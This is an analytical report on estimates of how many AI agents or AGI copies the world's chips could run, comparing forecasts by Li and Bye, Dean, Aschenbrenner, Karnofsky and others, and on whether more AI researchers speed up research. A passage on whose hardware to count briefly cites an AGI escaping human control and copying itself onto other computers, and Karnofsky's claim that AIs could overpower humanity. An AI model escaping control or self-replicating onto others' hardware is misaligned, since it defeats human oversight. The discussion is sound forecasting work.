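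The chips also have to be installed. Li and Bye warn that data centre construction could delay some of them. Epoch AI notes in its data on memory shipments that some chips may never go into service and that older ones lose value.

The growth rates used earlier to check Dean's forecast imply that manufacturers add 97.5 million H100-equivalents from 2025 through 2027. That is equivalent to about 39 million GB300s, each with 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed and 288 GB of memory.

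| Case | Concurrent agents | Agents per GB300 | Memory per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, low | 33 million | 0.85 | 340 GB |
| Frontier models, high | 171 million | 4.4 | 66 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 49 | 6 GB |

The last two columns are approximations, since a chip count based on memory supply could differ from one based on arithmetic speed. The memory includes each agent's share of the model's parameters. At the low end, an agent takes up more than one GB300. A very large model could need this much. In Dean's 10-trillion-parameter example, the record of 262,000 tokens alone would fill 328 GB.

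Emberson and Sevilla's May calculation for Epoch AI offers a partial check. They estimated that the 3.4 million Blackwell chips could generate 500 million tokens a second for long requests to Kimi K2.6, and assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. At those rates, the chips could serve at most 14 million agents writing at once, or about four per chip. This is close to the top of Li's frontier range but far below the 49 per chip implied for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model.

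Part of the difference probably comes from how the two calculations treat text that has already been processed. Emberson and Sevilla assume the chips process all 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens they write. A real agent mostly adds to a record that is already in memory, so the chips have much less to process at each step.

Li and Bye calculate the 1.9 billion figure for one efficient model, using their central assumption about hardware. More hardware than they assume, or an even more efficient model, would allow more agents, so the figure is not an upper bound, although Stewart (2026) calls it one in *The Epoch Brief*.

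### What separates 33 million from 171 million?

The two ends of the frontier range differ by a factor of five. Li and Bye's estimate of possible revenue gives a clue about where that factor comes from. They suppose that 20% of the compute serves paying customers at current API prices, the prices developers pay to use a model through their own software. AI companies would then earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If the lower revenue goes with the lower number of agents, the price of an agent-hour follows:

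20% × 33 million agents × 8,760 hours ≈ 58 billion agent-hours a year

$2.6 trillion ÷ 58 billion ≈ $45 per agent-hour

20% × 171 million agents × 8,760 hours ≈ 300 billion agent-hours a year

$5.3 trillion ÷ 300 billion ≈ $18 per agent-hour

Revenue varies by a factor of two and the number of agents by a factor of five, so the cases must differ in more than the amount of hardware. The figures would fit if the high case had about twice as much hardware as the low one and each of its agents needed about 40% as much hardware to run. This is an inference from rounded numbers. Pairing the lower revenue with the higher number of agents would give a price of $9, and the opposite pairing would give $92.

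At $18 to $45 an hour, running one agent nonstop for a year would cost roughly $160,000 to $390,000. Customers would have to get a lot of useful work out of the agent to justify that cost.

### How a benchmark counts agents

Most hardware benchmarks send a chip separate requests of fixed length. Coding agents instead run for hundreds of turns and routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens of earlier text, according to Artificial Analysis' *The benchmark for the agent era*. A chip that does well on short, separate requests may therefore do badly with agents.

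In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, each simulated agent replays a real coding session in which a model reasons, calls tools and edits code. The server keeps the earlier turns in its KV cache and processes only the new tokens. Artificial Analysis measures only periods when the chosen number of agents have all been active for at least 30 seconds, which keeps the lightly loaded start of a test from inflating the result. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the company then divides the server's total output by the number of chips, the hourly rent and the power they draw, which it measures during the test instead of using the manufacturer's rating. A system's agent count is the largest number it can run while meeting the speed targets.

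NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell chips led the first AA-AgentPerf results. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, but this account of the results is NVIDIA's own.

AgentX, a benchmark from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, models how an agent's work branches in more detail. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes a session as a graph of requests. Each turn of the main agent depends on the one before, but a turn can also launch subagents, and the main agent may have to wait for them. Subagents often start in bursts with fresh context, which causes sudden jumps in memory demand. When the fast memory is full, the server has to move some records to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and fetch them later.

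Subagents also make the number of agents ambiguous, because a session running five subagents could count as one agent or six. Li and Bye count sessions, which suggests one, but a session that often launches subagents needs more hardware than one that never does.

For AgentX, NVIDIA reports that a rack of 72 GB300s delivers up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as a server with eight H200s when both run DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when both run Kimi K3. These are the vendor's best cases. Memory probably explains much of the difference between the two figures. Eight H200s have only about 1.1 TB of memory, which is enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters (0.8 TB at 4 bits each) but not for Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion (1.4 TB). The rack has 20.7 TB and can hold either model with plenty of room for the agents' records. No single ratio between H200s and GB300s therefore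 holds for every model.

Software matters too. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports that running DeepSeek V4 Pro costs 10% more on Nvidia's B300 than on the older B200, with different serving software on each. Running it on AMD's MI355X costs 48% more than on the B200. Better software could change these rankings and the number of agents the same chips can run.

### A count that ages within months

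Each of these figures needs a date because agent capacity is growing quickly. Li reported in November 2026 that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. At that rate, the number of copies of the same model that the world's chips can run doubles every five and a half months. Updating a mid-2025 count using only the 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic speed would have given a figure 43% too low a year later.

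*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index used for this finding, an index that also accounts for communication between chips. By this measure, Nvidia's Blackwell family, including Blackwell Ultra, provides about 73% of the world's agent capacity but only 50% of total peak arithmetic speed. Google's TPU v7 provides about 14% of agent capacity.

Emberson and Sevilla had projected that capacity would grow more slowly, by about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long requests. The index seems to cover a year of unusually fast growth, when companies were replacing Nvidia's Hopper chips with Blackwell. Moving from an H200 to a GB300 raises a chip's agent capacity eightfold, while moving from a GB300 to its successor, the VR200, raises it only about 2.2-fold. Growth in new capacity is already lower, with chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 adding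 3.3 times as much as those sold a year earlier.

Even at 3.3-fold a year, capacity would grow sixfold between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. At that rate, Li's range for the end of 2027 implies that the chips of mid-2026 could have run only about 5 million to 29 million frontier agents.

The VR200 could also make Li's count too low. Converting memory supply into GB300s by the gigabyte misses any gain from faster memory or faster links between chips. If much of the 2.2-fold improvement comes from speed of this kind, the chips shipped in 2027 could run more agents than a count based on memory capacity would show.

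### Hours of work

The low end of Li and Bye's conversion by hours is 140 million full-time employees, more than the estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. They note that agents can also work much faster than people and that the quality of agents' work varies.

An hour of an agent's time is not interchangeable with an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded in 46% of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

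Tokens per task give a rough conversion from agents to human workers. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 an hour, and GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million to complete an hour-long software task, so each agent would do the work of 0.13 to 1.26 people. Multiplying Li's frontier range by these figures gives 4 million to 215 million human-equivalents running nonstop. Newer models may need fewer tokens than GPT-5, and the range doesn't account for tasks the agents can't do at all.

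### How many agents are running now?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. That is about a thousandth of Li's low figure, but Anthropic's count covers one platform at one company, more than a year before the end of Li's period. Dean's forecast is a closer comparison, with 300,000 AI researchers running at a single company in early 2027. That is ten times Anthropic's count, although Dean's researchers would do research with far less help than Anthropic's agents get.

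At 0.85 to 4.4 agents per GB300, the 30,000 agents would occupy between 17,000 and 89,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the agents would take up between 1% and 7% of that, and a smaller share of what it had by September. Dean's guess of 6% for AI researchers therefore looks reasonable, at least as an order of magnitude.

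OpenAI publishes the dollar value of its researchers' agent use, not the number of agents they run. In October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. At the $18 to $45 an hour implied by Li and Bye's revenue figures, that pays for two to six agents running around the clock. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, enough for 21 to 53 agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that this spending has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last long, since another year of it would bring the median to almost $10 million a day.

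Use is also growing quickly outside the laboratories. Tom's Hardware reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in August, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that agent use had grown 14-fold since February. The exact ratio is uncertain because OpenRouter sorts traffic by signs such as how often a user calls tools, and puts some in a mixed category.

Emberson and Sevilla cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all AI providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens a second, apparently including both text read and text written. If models read 25 tokens for each one they write, they write about 190 million a second, enough for 5.5 million agents running continuously at 35 tokens a second. The actual number of agents must be smaller, because much of this traffic is chat and search. At the same ratio of reading to writing, the world's Blackwell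 chips could have written 6 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025.

Emberson and Sevilla still expected a shortage of computing power. Token use has grown about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply. They also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as engineers at Meta or Apple, demand would reach between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second. The shortage would first affect agents with long records, which need the most hardware for each token they write.

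Li and Bye worry about the opposite outcome, a glut of agents. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. At $18 to $45 an agent-hour, that would keep 2.5 million to 6.4 million agents busy, or 4% to 8% of the number the chips could run. Lower prices would let customers hire more agents, and Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter. But if prices fall because each agent needs less hardware, the chips can run more agents too, and the share without paying work stays about the same.

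## Which inputs produce the spread?

The published counts range from 300,000 copies of GPT-4 to 1.9 billion agents, a factor of more than 6,000. The table below lists the inputs behind each count. A dagger (†) marks a figure the author did not state. Most of these follow from the author's other numbers. All human-equivalents work nonstop. Davidson's 3 trillion is missing because he didn't offer it as a forecast.

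| Estimate | Year assumed | Compute pool | Share running AIs | Running cost | Human benchmark | Speed (human = 1) | Copies | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 2023 | GPT-4's training chips, 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 100% | 10¹² FLOP per token | 10 tokens per second | 1 | 300,000 | 300,000, if expert-level |
| Davidson, hypothetical GPT-6 | Not stated | GPT-6's training chips, 3 × 10²² FLOP/s† | 100% | 10¹⁴ FLOP per token† | 10 tokens per second | 1 | 30 million | 30 million |
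| Steinhardt, GPT-2030 | 2030 | Its training chips, 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s† | 100% | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token† | 8 tokens per second | 1 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Karnofsky | About 2036 | Training chips, 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s† | 100% | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy | The brain | 1† | 317 million† | 317 million† |
| Aschenbrenner | 2027 | 9.5 million H100-equivalents† | 50% | $0.03 per 1,000 tokens | 1.7 tokens per second | 5 | 20 million† | 100 million |
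| Amodei, 2024 | About 2027 | One training cluster | 100% | Not stated | Not stated | 10 to 100 | "Millions" | 20 million to 900 million† |
| Amodei, 2026 | About 2027 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 10 to "hundreds" | 500,000 to 100 million† | 50 million to 10 billion† |
| Dean, first quarter | Early 2027 | One company, 7 million H100-equivalents | 6% | 10 trillion parameters | 13 tokens per second | 17† | 300,000 | 5 million† |
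| Dean, last quarter | Late 2027 | One company, 15 million H100-equivalents | 6% | 2 trillion parameters | 13 tokens per second | 32† | 600,000 | 19 million† |
| Dean, summary | End of 2027 | One company, 15 million to 20 million H100-equivalents | 6% | Not stated | 13 tokens per second | 50 | 1 million | 50 million† |
| caseymilkweed | End of 2024 | The world, 4 million H100-equivalents | 100% | Half an H100 per worker | Software tasks | Not stated | Not stated | 8 million |
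| Epoch AI, OpenAI | September 2025 | One company, 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 44% | 1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token | 8 to 280 tokens per second† | Not stated | Not stated | 2.3 million† |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | End of 2027 | The world's chips from 2025 to 2027, 97.5 million H100-equivalents† | 100% | 0.2 to 1.2 GB300s per agent† | None | Not stated | 33 million to 171 million | 4 million to 215 million† |
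| Li and Bye, efficient model | End of 2027 | The same chips | 100% | 0.02 GB300s per agent† | None | Not stated | 1.9 billion | Not stated |

### Similar output, different counts

Five of these estimates assume roughly the same total output of text. Each total is the estimated number of copies or people multiplied by the tokens per second assumed for each one. For OpenAI, the total is instead 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 220 million per second.

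| Estimate | Headline count | Tokens per second | Hardware running AIs (H100-equivalents) | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 300,000 copies | 69 million | 400,000 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million human-equivalents | 167 million | 4.75 million | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million eight-hour workers | 220 million | 480,000 | 1 to 6 × 10¹¹ |
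| Dean, last quarter of 2027 | 600,000 copies | 258 million | 1 million | 4 × 10¹² |
| Davidson, hypothetical GPT-6 | 30 million copies | 300 million | 30 million | 10¹⁴ |

The counts differ by a factor of up to 330, but the output by a factor of only 4.3. Using Aschenbrenner's unrounded output of 139 million tokens a second doesn't change the range.

The largest gap is between Aschenbrenner's count and Dean's for early 2027. It comes from three differences:

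2.4 (total output) × 8 (human token rate) × 17 (speed) ≈ 330

If a copy thinks 17 times as fast as a person, Dean counts it as one copy, while Aschenbrenner would count it as 17 human-equivalents. Aschenbrenner's figure for the number of tokens a person thinks in is also an eighth of Dean's. Only the factor of 2.4 comes from the chips producing more text.

The close match in output is partly luck, because larger hardware and larger models offset each other. Davidson's hypothetical company has about 260 times as much useful computation for running models as OpenAI had in 2025. But each token takes about 190 times as much computation as a GPT-5 token, so the company produces only 1.4 times as much text. This assumes GPT-5 needs 5.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the value that fits Epoch AI's totals.

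The tokens also come from models of very different ability. GPT-5 already exists and can do some of a researcher's tasks. Aschenbrenner's estimate is for a model that could replace a researcher, and Dean's is for a late-2027 model far better than any human researcher. If Dean's model needed as many tokens for an hour of human work as GPT-5 does on software tasks, its 258 million tokens a second would do the work of 0.9 million to 9 million people. The thinking speed he uses gives 19 million. He may be right that a better model would waste fewer tokens, but nobody can measure that until the model exists.

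Other estimates fall well outside this range. Davidson's copies of GPT-4 write a combined 3 million tokens a second, Steinhardt's copies of GPT-2030 write 12.5 million, and the 1 million fast copies in Dean's summary write 667 million. If each frontier agent that Li and Bye count wrote 35 tokens a second, the total would be between 1.2 billion and 6 billion tokens a second. The total is this large because their estimate covers all the world's chips.

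### Changing one input at a time

We can compare the inputs by starting from one case and changing one number at a time. In September 2025, OpenAI's chips for running models could deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for 220 million tokens a second, or 22 million human-equivalents at Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second per person. Epoch AI's figure is lower because it accounts for the many tokens GPT-5 uses on each task.

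| Input changed | Values tried | Resulting count | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost, taken from the brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per person | 12 million to 1,200 | 10,000 |
| Model size | 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per token | 116 million to 116,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute pool | 6% of OpenAI's chips to all the world's | 3 million to 550 million | 180 |
| Copies instead of human-equivalents | 10 to 100 times human speed | 2.2 million to 220,000 copies | 10 to 100 |
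| Text in each request | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 113 million to 2.8 million | 40 |
| Tokens per task | 36,000 to 1 million per hour of human work | 22 million to 0.8 million | 28 |
| Date | September 2025 to December 2027 | 22 million to 320 million | 15 |
| Human token rate | 1.7 to 10 tokens per second | 132 million to 22 million | 6 |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 9 million to 55 million | 6 |
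| Working hours | Nonstop to a 40-hour week | 22 million to 92 million | 4.2 |

The brain's computing power comes first because Carlsmith's plausible range for it covers four orders of magnitude. Of the estimates in the first table, only Karnofsky's depends on it. Estimates based on token counts don't need it.

The factor of 1,000 for model size depends on Davidson's hypothetical GPT-6, which has 50 trillion parameters. Across the range Epoch AI guesses for GPT-5, the factor is only 6. Li and Bye's two cases are a better test because both use the same chips. By their figures, those chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with frontier models. The DeepSeek agents may be less capable, though, so this ratio probably overstates the gain in finished work.

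The compute pool is mostly the estimator's choice, but the size of even a clearly named pool can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which only 12 million to 16 million were operating. It also suggests that about 12 million were operating in September, which is the figure used for the 550 million in the table.

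OpenAI's total also leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them would add about 25%, or 50% at most. Restricting a world count to the United States would lower it by a little over a quarter, since 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Speed can change a count by a factor of 100, but only for work that a copy can do faster than a person. 01.me reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of using desktop software, compared with 72.4% for people. But agents are no faster than people at this kind of work, so the factor doesn't apply to it.

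Request length matters because a chip must process the text it receives as well as write a reply. In a simplified calculation for the open model Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI found that a rack of 72 GB200 chips reaches its highest output with about 870 simultaneous users if each sends 8,000 tokens. If each user sends 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 130 users. Agents that keep earlier text in memory avoid much of this processing, so the factor of 40 is probably too high for them.

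Software can recover some of the loss. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Human token rate and tokens per task both affect how many tokens it takes to replace an hour of human work. The figures range from Aschenbrenner's 6,000 to GPT-5's 1 million, a factor of 167, which is nearly as large as the effect of the compute pool. Most of this range comes from differences in how many tokens models use, while disagreement over how fast people think accounts for a factor of 6.

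The effect of the date depends on whether total computing capacity or agent capacity is used to measure growth. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which gives the table's factor of 15 over 27 months. At the 4.6-fold annual growth that Li found for agent capacity, the factor would be 31.

The ranking would change with different extreme values, and multiplying the factors together would exaggerate the uncertainty because the inputs are related. For example, a smaller model needs less computation per token but may need more tokens to finish a task. Running copies faster can reduce total output, and companies will be running different models by a later date.

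Some of these differences are easy to remove. If authors state the pool, date, speed and working hours they assume, readers can convert their estimates to a common basis. Model size and tokens per task would still be uncertain.

### Karnofsky's count in FLOP/s

Karnofsky doesn't assign a token rate to his copies, so his estimate needs a comparison in FLOP/s. Dividing an estimate's useful computation by its number of human-equivalents gives the cost of one:

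| Estimate | Useful FLOP/s | FLOP/s per human-equivalent | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹³ | 2.3 million |
| Steinhardt, GPT-2030 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 million |
| Davidson, hypothetical GPT-6 | 3 × 10²² | 10¹⁵ | 30 million |
| Karnofsky | 3.2 × 10²² | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |

Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run one AI worker is twice Epoch AI's and about half of Steinhardt's, even though he based his on the brain and they based theirs on language models. His count of AI workers is about 140 times Epoch AI's because he assumes about 275 times as much hardware.

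Karnofsky assumes almost the same hardware as Davidson does for GPT-6, but gets ten times as many workers because he assumes each one needs a tenth of the computation. If Karnofsky had used Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker, he would have got 32 million workers, close to Davidson's 30 million. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, the same hardware could run from 317,000 to 3.2 billion workers.

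### Five methods for the same population

An exercise from 2024 shows how much the running cost matters even when the same people make all the estimates. Its authors asked how many AGIs the first company to build one could run, and tried five methods. They used projections of training runs and generally assumed that a run lasts 100 days and that the company then has the same amount of hardware for running the model. For 2030, with a person thinking at 13.3 tokens a second where the method needs a token rate, four of the methods give these results:

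| Method | Assumption about running cost | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Rises in proportion to training computation, starting from GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| Chip speed | The model is 100 times larger than GPT-4 | 20 million |
| Brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Flat cost | The same per token as GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The highest result is about 780,000 times the lowest. The fixed-ratio and flat-cost methods assume almost the same training run and the same human token rate, so nearly all of that difference comes from the computation per token, which is 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in the first method and about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP in the second.

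The fixed ratio is the least plausible assumption, as the authors recognised. Training takes three times as much computation per token as running the model, so GPT-3's ratio of 900 billion to 1 corresponds to 300 billion training tokens. If the ratio stays fixed, a 2030 model trains on no more text than GPT-3 did, and all the extra computation goes into making the model larger, to about 110 quadrillion parameters.

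Chinchilla scaling gives a much less extreme answer of 21 million AGIs, close to the results from chip speed and the brain. It implies that a training run of 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP produces a model with about 40 trillion parameters, and that the same hardware could generate 275 million tokens a second. The chip-speed method gives 261 million tokens a second, which falls among the five similar totals above. The agreement between the two methods is not independent evidence, because both assume that half of the growth in training computation, on a logarithmic scale, goes into a larger model.

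The flat-cost method has fitted the evidence on model size best so far. Its figure of 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token falls within the range Epoch AI guessed for GPT-5. However, the estimate of 6.1 billion AGIs also depends on the assumption that one token from the model is worth one token of human thought.

The fifth method relaxes that assumption with a term for capability per token, which is 0.1 if the model needs ten times as many tokens as a person. The authors wrote:

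population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capability per token)

This moves the result in the wrong direction. A model that needs ten times as many tokens should have a tenth of the population, but dividing by 0.1 makes the population ten times larger. The correct version is:

population = compute × capability per token ÷ inference per AGI

The paper's results do shrink as capability per token falls, so the mistake seems to be only in the written formula. The tested values range from 0.1 down to 0.00001, and at the lowest value the fixed-ratio method leaves a single AGI. GPT-5's performance on software tasks suggests a much narrower range. At 13.3 tokens a second, a person gets through 48,000 tokens in an hour, while GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million for the same work, which gives a capability per token of about 0.05 to 0.5. With those values, the flat-cost result for 2030 falls from 6.1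 billion to between 290 million and 2.9 billion.

The overall averages are less useful than the separate results. The authors averaged every figure from the first four methods across all the years they considered and got 2.8 billion. This combines populations for different years, such as 2025 and 2035, so the result depends on how many years the tables include. The flat-cost method contributes about 98% of the total because its later figures are so large. Without the ten highest and ten lowest figures, the average falls to 61 million. The authors also suggest that readers pick a single year, which is better than using the overall average.

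They then multiplied both averages by 24, which combines factors of 3 for work without sleep, 4 for several AGI projects and 2 for using training chips to run models. The results are 67.2 billion and 1.5 billion. The factor of 3 changes the unit from human-equivalents to workers on an eight-hour day, and the factor of 4 adds other developers' hardware. The chip-speed method already counts all the chips a leading company might have, so doubling its result counts the training chips twice.

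### Whose hardware should the estimate count?

One critic accepted counting only the developer's own hardware, but wanted that assumption stressed more. The critic argued that in many situations the relevant question is how many AGIs most of the world's chips could run. If somebody stole or leaked the model, people everywhere could run it, and an AGI that escaped human control might copy itself onto other computers. Even without either event, a company whose copies could do skilled remote work would earn more from each chip than other customers could. It could therefore outbid them for rented chips and use the income to rent more.

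The estimate assumed that competition between developers would limit how much hardware each could rent. The critic pointed out that if two companies had AGI, their bidding would decide which one got a chip, but the chip would run AGIs either way. This seems right for a count of all AGIs, though a rival's bids limit the number that one company can run.

The critic would divide the world's computation, including home computers, by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. For the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been operating at the end of 2025, the calculation is:

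16 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 160 million AGIs

That leaves out home computers and assumes every chip runs at its full rated speed. At 5% to 30% utilisation, the result is 8 million to 48 million.

The authors replied that long-term contracts would keep some chips out of the company's reach. They expected only a few developers near the frontier, so a small multiplier could cover the others. They also thought a barely general AI would be less likely to escape than a superhuman one. Another reader added that the company's income would depend on how quickly customers decided to spend money on its AGIs. The authors agreed that a count for the world's hardware would be interesting. The critic accepted that the first company might be limited to its own chips for a while, but thought this would matter only if something during that time changed what came later.

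Developments in 2026 give both sides some support. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% as demand grew. A company with fast-growing income can evidently rent even a competitor's hardware. But Anthropic's new contracts with Amazon and Google will add capacity over several years, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI hardware at the end of 2025.

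The developer's own chips seem the better basis for a count in the first few months, since even a very profitable company would need time to get more. The world's hardware is a better basis several years later. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, choosing one over the other would have changed the result about ninefold. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading companies together start with 20% of the world's hardware, and their hardware quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. Counting all the world's chips would then add only a quarter to their combined total.

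## Which conclusions hold across the range?

Authors who estimate the number of AI workers usually do so to support a larger claim. Karnofsky argues that AIs could outnumber and overpower humanity. Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* scenario argue that AI researchers could greatly speed up AI research. Epoch AI argues that AI labour could transform economic growth.

Each claim compares the AIs with a different group of people. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky uses the world's working-age population, about 5 billion. For AI research, the natural comparison is the staff of the leading AI companies, perhaps 10,000 people (a round figure, not a count). For growth, it is the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

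| Estimate | Human-equivalents, running nonstop | Share of 5 billion people of working age | Multiple of 10,000 researchers | Share of 3.5 billion workers, at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips in 2025 | 2.3 million | 0.05% | 230 | 0.3% |
| AI 2027 forecast, early 2027 | 5 million | 0.1% | 500 | 0.6% |
| AI 2027 forecast, summary | 50 million | 1% | 5,000 | 6% |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million | 2% | 10,000 | 12% |
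| Li and Bye, frontier models, one agent as one person | 33 million to 171 million | 0.7% to 3.4% | 3,300 to 17,000 | 4% to 20% |
| Karnofsky | 317 million | 6% | 32,000 | 38% |
| Li and Bye, efficient model, one agent as one person | 1.9 billion | 38% | 190,000 | 230% |
| Aschenbrenner after a speedup; Amodei, highest reading | 10 billion | 200% | 1 million | 1,200% |

Every estimate in the table is well above the research threshold. The smallest assumes that OpenAI moves all the chips serving its customers to research. If OpenAI used only 6% of its hardware, the share Dean allots to AI researchers, it would still have about 310,000 human-equivalents, or 31 times the staff. Only very pessimistic methods give a number below the threshold, such as the 2024 exercise's fixed ratio, which gave 7,800 AGIs in 2030.

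The other two thresholds are much harder to reach. Only the estimates in the last two rows exceed the world's workforce, and only the last, at 10 billion, exceeds the working-age population. Karnofsky's own figure is well short of 5 billion, and he relies on later growth to reach it.

### More researchers, faster research?

If the number of researchers determined the pace of research, the author with the most researchers should predict the fastest progress. In fact, Aschenbrenner expected 100 million of them to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, a tenfold speedup. In AI 2027, a much smaller workforce gets a fourfold speedup in March 2027 and a 50-fold one in September. In human-equivalents, the scenario's workforce in those two months is:

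March: 200,000 copies × 30 times human speed = 6 million human-equivalents, for 4 times the progress

September: 300,000 copies × 50 times human speed = 15 million human-equivalents, for 50 times the progress

The speedup in the scenario depends more on how good the copies are than on how many there are. The workforce grows 2.5-fold while the speedup grows 12.5-fold, from 4 to 50. If only the size of the workforce mattered, with the same diminishing returns in both months, the speedup would reach about 5. The remaining factor of ten must come from the September model, Agent-4, being a better researcher than any human.

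AI 2027 treats a 50-fold speedup as modest for so much labour, because the company lacks enough hardware for experiments. The baseline is the same company with the same chips but no AI help, so Agent-4 would have to get 50 times as much progress out of each chip-hour of experiments. That is a strong assumption about Agent-4's judgement, and running more copies would not make it more likely to hold.

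Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a more general reason to doubt that numbers are enough. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

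Economists' standard models allow for diminishing returns to research, but they also assume that enough researchers could make technology advance as fast as anyone liked. Trammell adds a ceiling:

effective research input = the smaller of (the research input available, the research input that current methods can use at once)

He uses "parallelization technology" to mean the tools and methods that set this ceiling, such as software for coordinating teams of agents. If these tools and methods allow at most 1 million researchers to work usefully at once, a company with 5 million makes no faster progress than one with 1 million, and neither does Aschenbrenner's company with 100 million.

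Experiments are one source of the ceiling. Each step of a training run has to wait for the one before, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't finish any of them sooner. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

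Coordination is the other source. Researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and spread out across the promising directions. AIs have a large advantage here, since new copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and records. But copies of one model share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

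AI 2027's choice of fewer, faster copies looks sensible. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do as much thinking as 15 million human-speed copies, and there are only a fiftieth as many to coordinate. They still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

The ceiling matters most for the feedback loop that many forecasts rely on, in which AI researchers find better algorithms, the company uses those to run more AI researchers, and so on. Trammell finds three possible outcomes once AI does all the research:

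| How fast the ceiling rises | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | Progress accelerates explosively, as in the standard models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research input | Progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

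In his model, as in the standard ones, the loop fails to take off if algorithms have historically improved more slowly than the research effort behind them has grown. If they have improved faster, which others take as evidence for an explosion, the outcome in his model still depends on the ceiling.

Nobody knows how high the ceiling is. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and finding the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work. Researchers could also study past improvements to NanoGPT to see which ones people could have found at the same time and which had to come one after another. Without such measurements, his argument is a good reason not to infer research speed from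 the number of workers, but we can't use it to estimate that speed. He also points out that copies could speed up research just by getting smarter, as they do in AI 2027.

### When people still do a tenth of the work

Trammell's model assumes that AIs can do every part of the research. In practice they are likely to master some tasks before others, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for that period. Even with unlimited computation, research capacity can't exceed:

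human researchers ÷ (1 − *α*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

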